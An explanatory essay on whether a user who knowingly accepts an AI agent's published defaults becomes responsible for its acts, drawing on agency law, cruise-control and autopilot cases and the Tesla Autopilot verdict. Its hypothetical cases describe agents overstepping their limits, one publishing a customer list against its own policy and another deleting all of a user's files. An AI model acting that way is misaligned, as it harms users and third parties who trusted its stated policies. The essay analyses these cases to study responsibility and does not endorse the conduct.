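# Does informed acceptance of an AI agent's defaults move responsibility to its user?

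## What is being asked, and what responsibility means here

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks with some independence, such as buying goods, sending messages or changing files. The person or firm that sets it to work is its user, and the company that makes it is its developer. Users never spell everything out, so much of what an agent does follows from its defaults, which are what it does when the user has given no instruction on the point. Some developers publish these defaults, and a default described to users before they start is a disclosed policy. A user who knows the relevant policies and their risks and goes ahead anyway has given informed acceptance. The question is whether that acceptance makes the user the one who has to answer for what the agent then does.

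American banks have already had to consider who is responsible for what a customer's AI agent does. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reported in October that Bank of America was limiting agents' access to customers' deposits until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that an AI authorises. According to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 make customers who give an outside agent access to their accounts responsible for what it does there, including its mistakes. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, found that several large banks also hold customers responsible, both when an agent makes a mistake and when it is hacked. Such terms are agreements between a bank and its customer, and neither the company that built the agent nor anyone else it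 harms is a party to them.

### Instructions, defaults and malfunctions

Definitions of an agent vary by field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and includes only products that can work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps they choose themselves, change things in the world instead of only conversing, and handle incomplete instructions. Software that orders a spare part may therefore qualify, while a chatbot that only suggests one does not. The last condition makes defaults unavoidable, because an agent that can act on a vague request has to fill the gaps with something.

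Human agents have the same difficulty, and US law has an answer for them. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a principal (the person or company an agent acts for) who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier. The agent has implied authority to pick one, because an agent may do what they reasonably understand the task to need. If the principal also sets a $100 limit and a 10 a.m. deadline, an agent who pays UPS $95 when the Postal Service charges $75 has probably stayed within that authority, provided there was reason to doubt the Postal Service. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and owes the principal the extra $50. Riedl and Desai add that software is not an agent in this legal sense. It never agreed to serve anyone, and nobody can collect $50 from it, so some person or company has to bear the loss.

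An instruction comes from the user, who tells the agent to order this part from that supplier. A default comes from the developer and applies when the user gives no instruction. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the behaviour it intends for its models in a document called the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company describes defaults as overridable starting points, the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and distinguishes them from hard rules, which no user can override. The two look alike to a user who says nothing, but leaving a default alone is a choice of sorts, since the user could have changed it. With a hard rule, the user can choose only whether to use the product.

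The distinction between defaults and instructions is less clear than this suggests. Overriding some defaults in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) takes an explicit instruction, but a hint is enough for others. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree beforehand on what the model may spend, which data it may use and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and waits for approval. Once the user approves, the model's guess becomes something very close to an instruction.

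In a malfunction, the agent does something that neither the user's instruction nor the developer's default calls for. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tidier desktop and the model deletes all the files. Publishing the defaults helps people tell malfunctions from intended behaviour, which OpenAI gives as one reason for publishing them. Users of most agents have less information to judge by. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

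### The repair shop

Suppose a developer does better than this, and the owner of a small repair shop installs its agent to order parts, chase invoices and manage customer records. The agent has three published defaults. It buys a substitute costing up to 15% more when a part is out of stock, writes to every address on file for a customer whose invoice is 14 days overdue, and never shares customer data. The owner reads all three, changes nothing and switches the agent on.

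In case A, a $400 part is out of stock and the agent buys a substitute for $460, exactly at the 15% limit. The substitute does not fit. Only the owner loses anything, and the owner knew the rule, so this looks like the easiest case for saying that the owner took the risk. Kiplinger, in *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026), reports that banks see such purchases much as if the customer had handed a credit card to a friend who then bought the wrong thing. There is still room for doubt, because the owner accepted a price range, and the published default does not cover the judgement needed to pick a part that fits. Wagman (2026) sums up the objection in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Price limits also don't help users who never think to set one. Among the real incidents that Riedl and Desai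 collect is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

In case B, an invoice passes the 14-day mark and the agent sends a reminder to every address on file, including one that belongs to the customer's employer. The customer loses a $5,000 contract as a result. The agent has done exactly what its developer said it would do. The late payment gave the shop a reason to write to the customer, but hardly to the employer. The customer is a third party, meaning someone who is affected by the agent's act but agreed to nothing. The customer may not know that software sent the reminder, since Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not by default tell outsiders that they are AI. According to Riedl and Desai, computer scientists have mostly theorised about the agent and its user and left out third parties, whereas third parties are central to the law of agency.

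In case C the agent violates its stated policy by publishing the shop's customer list, and a customer loses $20,000. The loss again falls on a third party, but this time the owner can point out that the agent did the opposite of what they accepted.

That reply is strong but incomplete, because developers are fairly open that their models depart from the published text. OpenAI gives several causes. Training can lag behind the document, which describes behaviour up to about three months ahead. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that make it behave wrongly elsewhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document. An owner who had read such warnings would know both the policy and that the agent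 might break it. Does accepting a policy include accepting a known tendency to depart from it? A developer could call that tendency a disclosed risk like any other. The owner could answer that a promise never to share customer data is meaningless if it comes with permission to break it.

In cases A and B the agent follows its disclosed policy, but the loss falls on the owner in A and on a stranger in B. In C the loss also falls on a stranger, but the agent doesn't follow the policy. Anyone who gives the same answer about responsibility in all three cases needs to explain why neither difference matters.

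### Four questions inside one

People who ask who is responsible for the published customer list may have any of four things in mind.

They may be asking the moral question of whom the customer can rightly blame. Someone is accountable for an act when others may rightly blame them for it, or ask them to answer for it or put it right. The entry *Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that judging a person responsible means attributing certain powers and capacities to them, and taking their behaviour to have arisen in the right way from the use of those powers and capacities.

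Or they may want to know who has to pay the customer. This is a question of liability, meaning accountability that courts enforce, usually through damages. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) sets out the main routes in US law. The customer might sue a company in the supply chain over a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. The customer might instead accuse the owner of carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent. A third route is vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the paying party was not at fault. Legal scholars still disagree about which of these routes suits an AI agent, and a customer could in principle try more than one.

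A further question is whether the owner or the developer ultimately bears the loss. If the owner pays the customer $20,000 and then asks the developer for the money, the contract between them matters a great deal. Gabison and Xian argue that providers and users need such a contract to apportion losses. Case A raises little besides this question, since no stranger is involved, and the answer can depend on which card the agent used to pay. An expert consulted by Kiplinger said American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by an AI.

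Lastly, there are public penalties. In the European Union, a data protection authority can fine a firm for mishandling personal data whether or not any customer sues, and the money does not go to the customer. Riedl and Desai note that human agents who misbehave can face financial and even criminal penalties but software cannot, so penalties too must fall on a person or a company.

The answers can differ. An owner might owe the customer the full $20,000 under a rule that ignores fault, recover all of it from the developer, and deserve no blame. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, expect legal responsibility to follow moral responsibility in many cases where people and AI systems act together, because much the same considerations bear on both: whether the act expressed the intentions of the user or the developer, and whether either could have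 foreseen or controlled it. That seems right for claims that depend on fault, but it is much less obvious for vicarious liability, which exists to make people liable even when they did nothing wrong.

### From causing harm to being accountable for it

The moral question also needs to be divided, because people can be involved in a harm to very different degrees. Clatterbuck and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher David Shoemaker, distinguish four levels of involvement. They illustrate these with an example from another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, in which an adult plans and supervises a bank robbery while a child carries the gun and does most of the work.

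A driver who has a seizure and crashes into a bank, giving robbers their opening, is only causally responsible for the robbery, because the driver intended nothing. A child who joins the robbery thinking it is a game intends the act, so the robbery is attributable to the child. A child who knows that the point is to get money but does not grasp what is wrong with stealing is answerable, because the child can give reasons for the act. An adult who understands both the reasons and the wrong is accountable, even without having touched the gun.

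Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that an AI agent gets far up this ladder. To be accountable, it would have to appreciate its reasons for acting and be able to defend or change its conduct in response to principled criticism. In 2024 they thought it unclear whether AI systems went beyond merely causing things. Agents have since become far better at giving reasons for a plan and revising it when someone objects, so the argument now depends more on whether they appreciate those reasons, which is harder to test. Even if the agent is like the child in the robbery, the comparison is difficult because the repair shop case involves two adults instead of one, the owner who set the agent to work and the developer who wrote its defaults.

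The ladder simplifies its source. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, treats three conceptions of responsibility as distinct kinds, and mere causing is not among them. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book *Responsibility from the Margins* ties attributability to a person's character, answerability to their judgement and accountability to their regard for others, and holds that someone can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title as the 2011 paper, rejects the division. She argues that being morally responsible for something means being open in principle to a demand to justify it, and that accountability is what this amounts to when someone has broken an obligation to others.

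Their disagreement matters for case B. If the owner read the reminder rule but never thought about whose addresses were on file, Shoemaker's fitting response would depend on whether this was poor judgement or a lack of regard for the customer. Smith holds people responsible for many unintentional omissions because what we fail to notice generally reflects what we think is important, so for her the owner may have something to justify even though the thought never arose. On either account, an owner who didn't know about the rule could say little about why the letter went out, but one who read it and left it on can fairly be asked for reasons. So can the developer, who also knew the rule and had reasons for choosing it.

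### Four answers

One view is that the user is responsible, because a person who knows how an agent behaves and uses it anyway has made its acts their own. Others hold that the maker is still responsible for the defaults it chose and the warnings it gave, much as a federal jury in Florida found Tesla partly to blame in 2025 for a fatal crash. A third view is that anyone who uses an agent for their own ends should be responsible to the people it harms, as employers are for their employees, whether or not they accepted its defaults. A fourth is that user and developer share responsibility, in proportions that may depend on how far the agent is the user's proxy and how far it is an off-the-shelf tool.

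## The view that the user answers: cruise control and the autopilot

The case for holding the user responsible starts from duties that people have before they use any device. Drivers must keep to the speed limit, and a shop must take some care with its customers' details. If people could hand over responsibility along with the task, they could escape a duty by buying the right product, and those the duty protects would lose out through a choice they had no part in. American courts faced this problem decades ago, when drivers caught speeding blamed their cruise control.

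### Two speeding drivers

Police in New Jersey clocked Milton Packin at 69 miles per hour in a 50-mile zone. Packin said his cruise control was supposed to hold the speed he set on a dial until he braked or switched it off. He'd had it repaired early that morning, then set it to 50 and did not look at the speedometer again. By his account the car "took off", and he was stopping or had already stopped when a trooper flagged him down. He argued that the cruise control had been driving, not him, and that setting the dial to 50 showed that he meant to obey the limit.

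In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected both arguments. The judges held that someone who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it, and remains just as responsible if the device fails to do what the law requires of the driver. Packin's intentions did not matter, because a speeding conviction did not depend on them. He also "had but to touch the brake" to disengage the device and slow down.

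A Kansas judge convicted Keith Baker of driving at 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. Baker said that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that he had tried the off button, the coast button and the brakes without immediate success. He later had the device repaired. The trial judge refused to hear this account as a defence, so it was never tested, and sentenced him to pay $10 and costs. Baker accepted that speeding in Kansas was an absolute-liability offence, meaning that the prosecution need not prove guilty intent. But he argued that even such an offence requires a voluntary act, and that he had not sped voluntarily.

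The Court of Appeals of Kansas, in *State v. Baker* (1977), accepted part of this. The judges had no doubt that a driver has a valid defence when the speeding results from something unforeseen that the driver did not cause and could not prevent. They thought Baker had no such defence because he had switched on the cruise control himself and had, or should have had, absolute control over it. They added that he had evidently stopped when the police told him to.

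### Why a broken brake was different

Baker relied on earlier drivers whom courts had let off. One of them, Kremer, had gone through a flashing red light in Minneapolis because his brakes failed, though they had never given him trouble before. The Supreme Court of Minnesota reversed his conviction in *State v. Kremer* (1962). The court reasoned that lawmakers may punish people who had no criminal intent because people can usually prevent such violations with ordinary care. That reason does not apply when the driver was not careless and never meant to go forward. *State v. Miller*, a later Minnesota decision, similarly explains that Kremer did nothing to cause the failure and could not control it.

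Another driver, Weller, was in a 45-mile-per-hour zone in Meriden, Connecticut, when the spring that closes his car's throttle broke. He pulled the accelerator pedal up, but the car kept gaining speed. It entered a radar zone at 72 miles per hour and left it at 80. He then shifted into neutral and stopped at the roadside before any officer signalled to him. In *State v. Weller* (1967), the Connecticut Appellate Court found no evidence that he had intended to drive at that speed and ordered his acquittal.

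The Court of Appeals of Kansas thought these cases differed significantly from Baker's because brakes and throttles are essential to operating a car, whereas Baker had "voluntarily delegated partial control" to a cruise control. The court's reasoning depends almost entirely on this distinction, because the facts are otherwise similar. Weller regained control by his own efforts, and Baker said that he did too, after trying three different controls. If the test were how hard a driver had tried to slow down, Baker would not obviously have a weaker case.

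A better defence of the distinction, which the judges did not spell out, is that Baker could have avoided the risk by keeping his own foot on the accelerator, as most people did, while Kremer and Weller could have avoided theirs only by not driving. Baker used an optional device for his own convenience, and other people on the road shared the danger when it failed.

But what counts as optional can change. A repair shop that installs an agent this year can go back to chasing invoices by hand. After five years, when the bookkeeper has left and nobody remembers how the old system worked, the agent may be more like the brakes than the cruise control. Some courts have ignored the distinction between optional and essential equipment. The Kansas judges cited an Ohio case, *Kettering v. Greene* (1966), in which the state's supreme court reinstated the conviction of a city bus driver who ran a stop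 sign when the brakes failed. The driver had no warning of the failure and was not responsible for maintaining the brakes, so the conviction did not depend on whether the driver had delegated anything.

### The argument from voluntary delegation

The cruise-control rulings suggest a more general argument that people are responsible for what a device does if they could have done the task themselves but freely chose to use the device, knew what it was for, could take over when it went wrong, and already had a duty to do the task properly.

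Each condition has some moral force. An employee whose boss insists on the device is less responsible than someone who chose it. Someone who had no idea what a device does can hardly have chosen its effects. The ability to take over matters because we don't usually blame people for what they could not stop. A prior duty explains why the user has to answer to other people, and not merely put up with a disappointing purchase.

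The courts did not need all four. The New Jersey court relied on the driver's duty and his ability to brake. In the Kansas case, Baker said the brake pedal had not worked at first, and the judges replied that he should have had control. Under that reasoning, a driver has to guarantee that he can take over, even when in fact he can't. Neither court examined whether the driver understood the device, although Packin clearly did, since he described how it worked.

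### The pilot in command

Aviation has used automatic control for longer. Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first flew successfully in 1913, and autopilots became standard on airliners in the 1950s. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations), this pilot is "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft and has final authority over how to do so, with no exception for automatic flight. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, the text of a European rule, makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not". It also requires pilots to learn all the available information relevant to a flight before it begins. The eCFR's *Remote pilot in command* makes American drone pilots directly responsible too, although they are not on board.

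According to Stanford CIS's *A Brief History of Robot Law*, the law professor Ryan Calo begins his survey of robots in American courts with a 1947 crash involving an Army fighter on autopilot. The fighter was flying at 220 miles per hour over Wauseon, Ohio, when it hit a small plane, killing Walter Hyde and his passenger, Joanne Kyle. The Army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds. He never saw the other plane and learned that he had hit it only after he returned to his base.

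In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the federal District Court for the Northern District of Ohio found that those in charge of the Army plane had failed to keep a proper lookout and had broken air traffic rules. It awarded a total of $19,882.50 against the US government. The judge wrote that those in charge of a plane under "robot control" have an unavoidable obligation to keep a constant lookout.

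This decision is in some ways a better guide to AI agents than the speeding cases, because it concerned compensation for strangers and nobody suggested that the autopilot had malfunctioned. The autopilot held the plane on its course, but the pilot failed to keep a proper lookout, which the autopilot did not do for him. The court also required fault. Under the same reasoning, the government would not have had to pay if the pilot had kept a proper lookout and hit the small plane anyway.

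NTSB (1994), an order by the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals against penalties, considers when a pilot may rely on someone else's work. Controllers had cleared an Eastern Airlines flight approaching Atlanta to descend to 12,000 feet. The first officer read the figure back correctly but set the altitude selector to 10,000, and the aircraft reached 10,600 before controllers noticed. The captain said that he had reasonably relied on his colleague. Under the Board's test, that defence succeeds only if the task belonged to someone else, the captain had no separate duty or ability to check, and there was no reason to doubt the other person's work. The captain lost because he knew that planes normally left Atlanta at 10,000 feet and thought it an odd altitude for arriving, so he should have asked the controllers. The regulator waived his penalty.

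Under the D.C. Circuit's *Wayne C. Nutsch v. National Transportation Safety Board*, the defence requires the pilot to have relied on a co-pilot or other crew member for a duty assigned to that person. An autopilot is not a crew member, so relying on one presumably doesn't relieve the captain of the duty. Still, the Board's conditions are a sensible list of what makes relying on anyone reasonable, and they are easy to apply to an AI agent.

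Pilots have help in carrying this responsibility. For large aircraft, the eCFR's *Flight guidance system* requires manufacturers to give each pilot a quick way to disengage the autopilot, and to make it safe for a pilot to overpower it. The cockpit must show which mode the system is in (the position of a switch is not enough), and a light and a sound must warn the crew when the autopilot disengages. The pilot in command must also be properly qualified, according to the US definition quoted by AOPA, an association of pilots, whereas a user needs no qualification to turn on an AI agent that chases invoices.

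### Where the pilot's responsibility looks unfair

In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) reviewed autopilot litigation in the United States. They found that courts had consistently held the pilot responsible, and in most cases the airline too, whether the pilot used the autopilot, used it wrongly, left it off or acted on false information from it. In a 1975 Maryland case, a small plane crashed in the wake of a large jet, and the court blamed the pilot partly for not engaging the autopilot.

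There are exceptions. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a malfunctioning autopilot threw the plane into a violent manoeuvre and injured a passenger. A California appeal court held that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In another case, a federal appeal court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, Piper Aircraft, on evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned when it was time to disengage it. Elish and Hwang note that such evidence is rare because crashes destroy most of it. The shortage of verdicts against manufacturers may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of proof as to a principle that the user is responsible. An AI agent's mistakes could be easier to trace if someone keeps records.

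Elish and Hwang object that the human operator becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for actions spread across a whole system. They want the designers of the software and its controls to be held responsible too. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who gets the blame for an automated system's behaviour despite having had little control over it.

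The Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people, illustrates the worry. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to understand what was happening. News reports concentrated on their errors, although the manufacturer's planes had a known, unfixed problem with sensors icing over. The pilots were formally back in charge, but they had little chance of using their authority well.

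This doesn't refute the argument from delegation, which already requires that the user be able to take over, but it shows how easily a court or an investigator can assume that ability because someone was at the controls. Whether a person can take over also depends on how fast they can respond. Federal guidance from 2011 for small planes assumed that pilots would need up to three seconds to respond after noticing a malfunction in cruise, and one second during the approach to landing. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies behind those figures.

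### How far the comparison reaches

Kansas could punish people for speeding without blaming them much. The Court of Appeals of Kansas said that the trial judge might well have heard Baker's evidence in mitigation, which suggests that a broken cruise control could make a driver less blameworthy, though no less guilty. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *8-1336*, the official record of the speeding law, which the state repealed in 1996, also summarises the ruling as one about absolute liability. So these cases settle only who pays a fine, not whom a victim may rightly blame or who would have had to pay if Baker had hit somebody.

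Other courts might have disagreed even about the fine. In Minnesota and Connecticut a driver had to intend the act itself, and Packin, who set his dial to 50, did not intend to drive at 69. A Minnesota court could still have convicted him for not checking his speedometer. It would have had weaker grounds for convicting Baker, if his account was true.

Neither court asked what the drivers knew about the risk, which is awkward for the view that informed acceptance moves responsibility. Packin and Baker were responsible because they had handed over a task that was theirs, and they would have been just as guilty whether or not they had read the manual. Knowledge matters only to the Kansas defence for unforeseen events, since a driver who has read that the control sometimes sticks can hardly claim surprise when it does. On that view, disclosure only removes an excuse from a user who is already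 responsible.

Disclosure can also help the maker. In a Maryland case from 1962 that Elish and Hwang describe, a passenger plane flew into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had turned off the autopilot by accident because a switch had no guard. The suit against Bendix, which made the autopilot, failed because the company had warned in its manual that this could happen.

The biggest difference between the two kinds of device is who chooses the settings. A cruise control has one setting that matters, and Packin chose 50 himself. The owner of the repair shop did not come up with the 15% margin, the 14-day deadline or the rule about writing to every address. If a carmaker sold a cruise control that by default held the car five miles per hour above the posted limit, and explained this clearly in the manual, a driver who read the manual and left the setting alone could hardly complain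 about a speeding ticket. Most of us would still want an explanation from the carmaker, even though the driver was guilty. The Florida jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* likewise found the maker partly to blame although a driver was behind the wheel.

An agent's function is also harder to know than that of a cruise control, which does one thing and shows the result on the speedometer. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that the behaviour of robots and AI systems is "emergent", so people may not be able to predict it. Calo makes a similar point about robots that solve problems in ways people wouldn't. A user can read that an agent buys substitutes for out-of-stock parts without having much idea what it will treat as a substitute.

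### The repair shop's three losses

In case A the agent paid $460 for a substitute part that did not fit. Nobody else lost anything, so the owner broke no duty to other people, and the argument for holding the owner responsible depends on what the owner chose and knew. That makes the owner responsible for the extra $60, but hardly for the agent's poor choice of part. The speeding cases don't help the developer here, because they concern what drivers owe the public. Neither court considered whether Packin could claim against whoever had repaired his cruise control that morning, or Baker against the manufacturer.

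The argument fits case B best, where the agent sent a reminder to a customer's employer and the customer lost a $5,000 contract. The owner switched the agent on, knew that it would write to every address on file and could have changed the rule. As with the Army fighter, the device worked as intended and the person in charge failed to check who could be harmed. The owner may reply that they didn't know one of the addresses was an employer's. But the file was the shop's own, so the owner could have checked it, and anyone who remembered taking down work addresses had a reason to do so, like the captain who found 10,000 feet odd. The argument is weakest on duty, because a speed limit is explicit, whereas it's far less clear what a shop owes a customer when it writes to them about a late payment. If the owner had no legal duty to be discreet, the customer may have good reason to blame them but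 no claim to the $5,000.

On this view, the owner also answers for case C, in which the agent published the customer list against its own policy, and the owner's acceptance of that policy is irrelevant. This should be the hardest case for the view, since the owner accepted the opposite of what happened. But Packin's and Baker's cruise controls also did the opposite of what the drivers wanted, and both men lost their cases. If the shop had a duty to keep its customers' data private, giving the records to an agent did not end that duty.

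The owner's best reply is that they had less control than Baker. His car took time to gain speed and he had several ways to slow it down, whereas the owner can't undo the damage once an agent has published a customer list. Under the Kansas test, the owner would have to show that the leak was unforeseen and that they neither caused it nor could have prevented it. An owner who had read a developer's warning that its models sometimes depart from their policies would struggle to call the leak unforeseen. The owner could also have prevented it by keeping the customer list away from the agent, just as Baker could have left his cruise control off. This last argument is strong against an owner who only wanted the agent to order parts but connected the customer records anyway. It is weaker against one who wanted the agent to chase invoices, because it could not do that without names and addresses,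 though the owner could still have written the letters by hand.

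## The view that the maker still answers: design, warnings and the Tesla verdict

The speeding cases were about what drivers owe the state. Under product liability law, people injured by a machine can also claim compensation from its maker. In most American states they can do so if the design was unreasonably dangerous or the warnings were inadequate, and a user's carelessness does not automatically defeat the claim. This branch of law offers the best-developed reasons for holding a maker responsible even when the user knew the risks.

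### Why a warning may not be enough

The first reason is that the maker is better placed to prevent the harm. A driver makes decisions about one car, while the maker decides how every car it sells will behave and can learn from thousands of drivers what people actually do. Suppose a maker knows that, however clearly it warns them, a few drivers in every thousand will trust the steering too much and look away. Those drivers are at fault, but the maker could predict the crashes. If a cheap software change would prevent half of them, the warning is no reason not to make it.

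Warnings also reach only some of the people at risk. A pedestrian never sees the manual and has no say in whether the driver buys the car. Drivers who accept a danger may give up their own right to complain about it, but it is hard to see how they could give up a pedestrian's.

A design can also encourage the misuse that its maker warns against. Drivers using ordinary cruise control still have to steer, which helps keep their eyes on the road. If the car steers too, and does it well for hours, they have little left to do. A maker that tells them to stay alert is then asking for something its product has made harder.

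None of this makes the maker responsible for every accident, since almost any product can hurt someone if used badly enough. Florida law, which governed the Tesla case, has two tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Neither test depends on whether the particular user had accepted the danger.

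### What the driver knew

The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* had received many warnings. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what the jury would hear.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which controlled the car's speed, kept its distance from the car ahead and steered it within its lane. Autopilot was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 while the car went on steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously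 injured. The car's software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the automatic braking.

Tesla had given McGee several warnings. Before first using Autosteer, he had to enable it on the touchscreen, where a message told him to do so only if he was willing to pay close attention to the road. Each time he engaged it, another message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. About a minute before the crash, the display told him that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The owner's manual, which he could open on the touchscreen, said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, and that relying on automatic emergency braking to avoid a collision could result in death.

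McGee never read the manual, but he testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he was responsible for driving safely even when it was on, and that he, not the car, had to notice stop signs. He also knew that the car couldn't stop in all circumstances. Yet he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car.

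Autopilot had also warned McGee directly. It locked drivers out for the rest of a trip if they repeatedly ignored its prompts to pay attention, and it had locked him out 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, often twice within ten minutes. He frequently got around the lock-out by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lock-out. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

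So McGee knew who was supposed to be in charge but was wrong about what the machine would do if he failed. Someone can accept that responsibility without accepting the actual risk, because they think the risk is much smaller than it is. The lock-outs complicate this defence, since they were repeated warnings that he wasn't paying enough attention. But they were also warnings to Tesla, which could have made them last longer.

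### Whether Autopilot caused the crash

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash. An attentive driver could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The victims' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, admitted that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and Cummings had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped things more often than other drivers.

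Bloom refused. Under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, so the victims had to show only that Tesla's design was more likely than not a substantial factor, even if it wasn't the main one. She thought they had enough evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that letting people use it on unsuitable roads increased the danger. According to the manual, Autopilot was only for highways, but the software let McGee use it on a rural two-lane road where pedestrians often walked.

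Tesla could also have foreseen the problem. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla did not respond. Moore said that the crash would not have happened if, for example, Tesla had disabled Autosteer for a week after three lock-outs. Cummings thought that the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day.

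Causation still seems the weakest part of the case against Tesla. Nobody can know whether McGee would have kept his eyes on the road in an ordinary car. Bloom acknowledged this, but at that stage she had to read the evidence in the victims' favour, and they did not have to rule out the possibility that he would have looked away anyway. She decided only that a reasonable jury could find that the design had contributed to the crash.

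### Whether Tesla's warnings were adequate

In Florida a maker need not warn people about an obvious danger or one they already know about. Tesla argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she thought reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious. The name suggested more independence than the car had, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. There was no evidence that McGee had heard this, but that didn't matter, because the test is whether the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person.

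Although McGee had admitted that driving was his job, Bloom compared him to the captain of a ship or plane, who is ultimately responsible for the voyage but trusts a capable copilot to step in. A jury could therefore find that he had not fully understood the danger.

Bloom then considered the warnings. Florida courts expect a warning to mention the harm that may follow if people ignore it. The messages on the display told McGee what to do without saying what might happen otherwise, so she treated them more as instructions than as warnings. The manual did mention injury and death, and she found that its wording appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous". But McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings in Florida because better wording could not have helped someone who never read it. Bloom let the claim continue because Cummings said that the manual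 was hard to reach through the touchscreen, which might make Tesla partly to blame for McGee not reading it.

This last argument is rather weak, since McGee knew there was a manual and never opened it. The victims' lawyers themselves cited his testimony that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read it. That hurts their argument about warnings but helps their argument about design, because if people go on trusting a machine after reading that they shouldn't, the design has to change.

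Bloom dismissed two other claims. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Florida requires that the injured person relied on the false statement, and neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the victims had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from what Tesla intended, though they argued that the law had not yet worked out how to classify mistakes in AI software.

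### The verdict and its arithmetic

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Even so, Tesla had to pay only its own percentage of the compensation. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury awarded Benavides's parents $59 million. Total compensation was $129 million before the reduction for McGee's fault, which leaves $70 million for Angulo.

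| | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so the jury's finding that McGee was 67% responsible did not reduce them. Tesla did not owe McGee's $86.43 million share of the compensation, so for that part the victims had only whatever he had agreed to pay in the settlement.

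### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she found that the evidence "more than supports" it, while Tesla still blamed McGee alone. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858), and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

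In its earlier motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that McGee alone caused the injuries, and that it had no duty to warn him but had warned him extensively. It also argued that the jury should not have heard about Musk's statements or other, dissimilar accidents.

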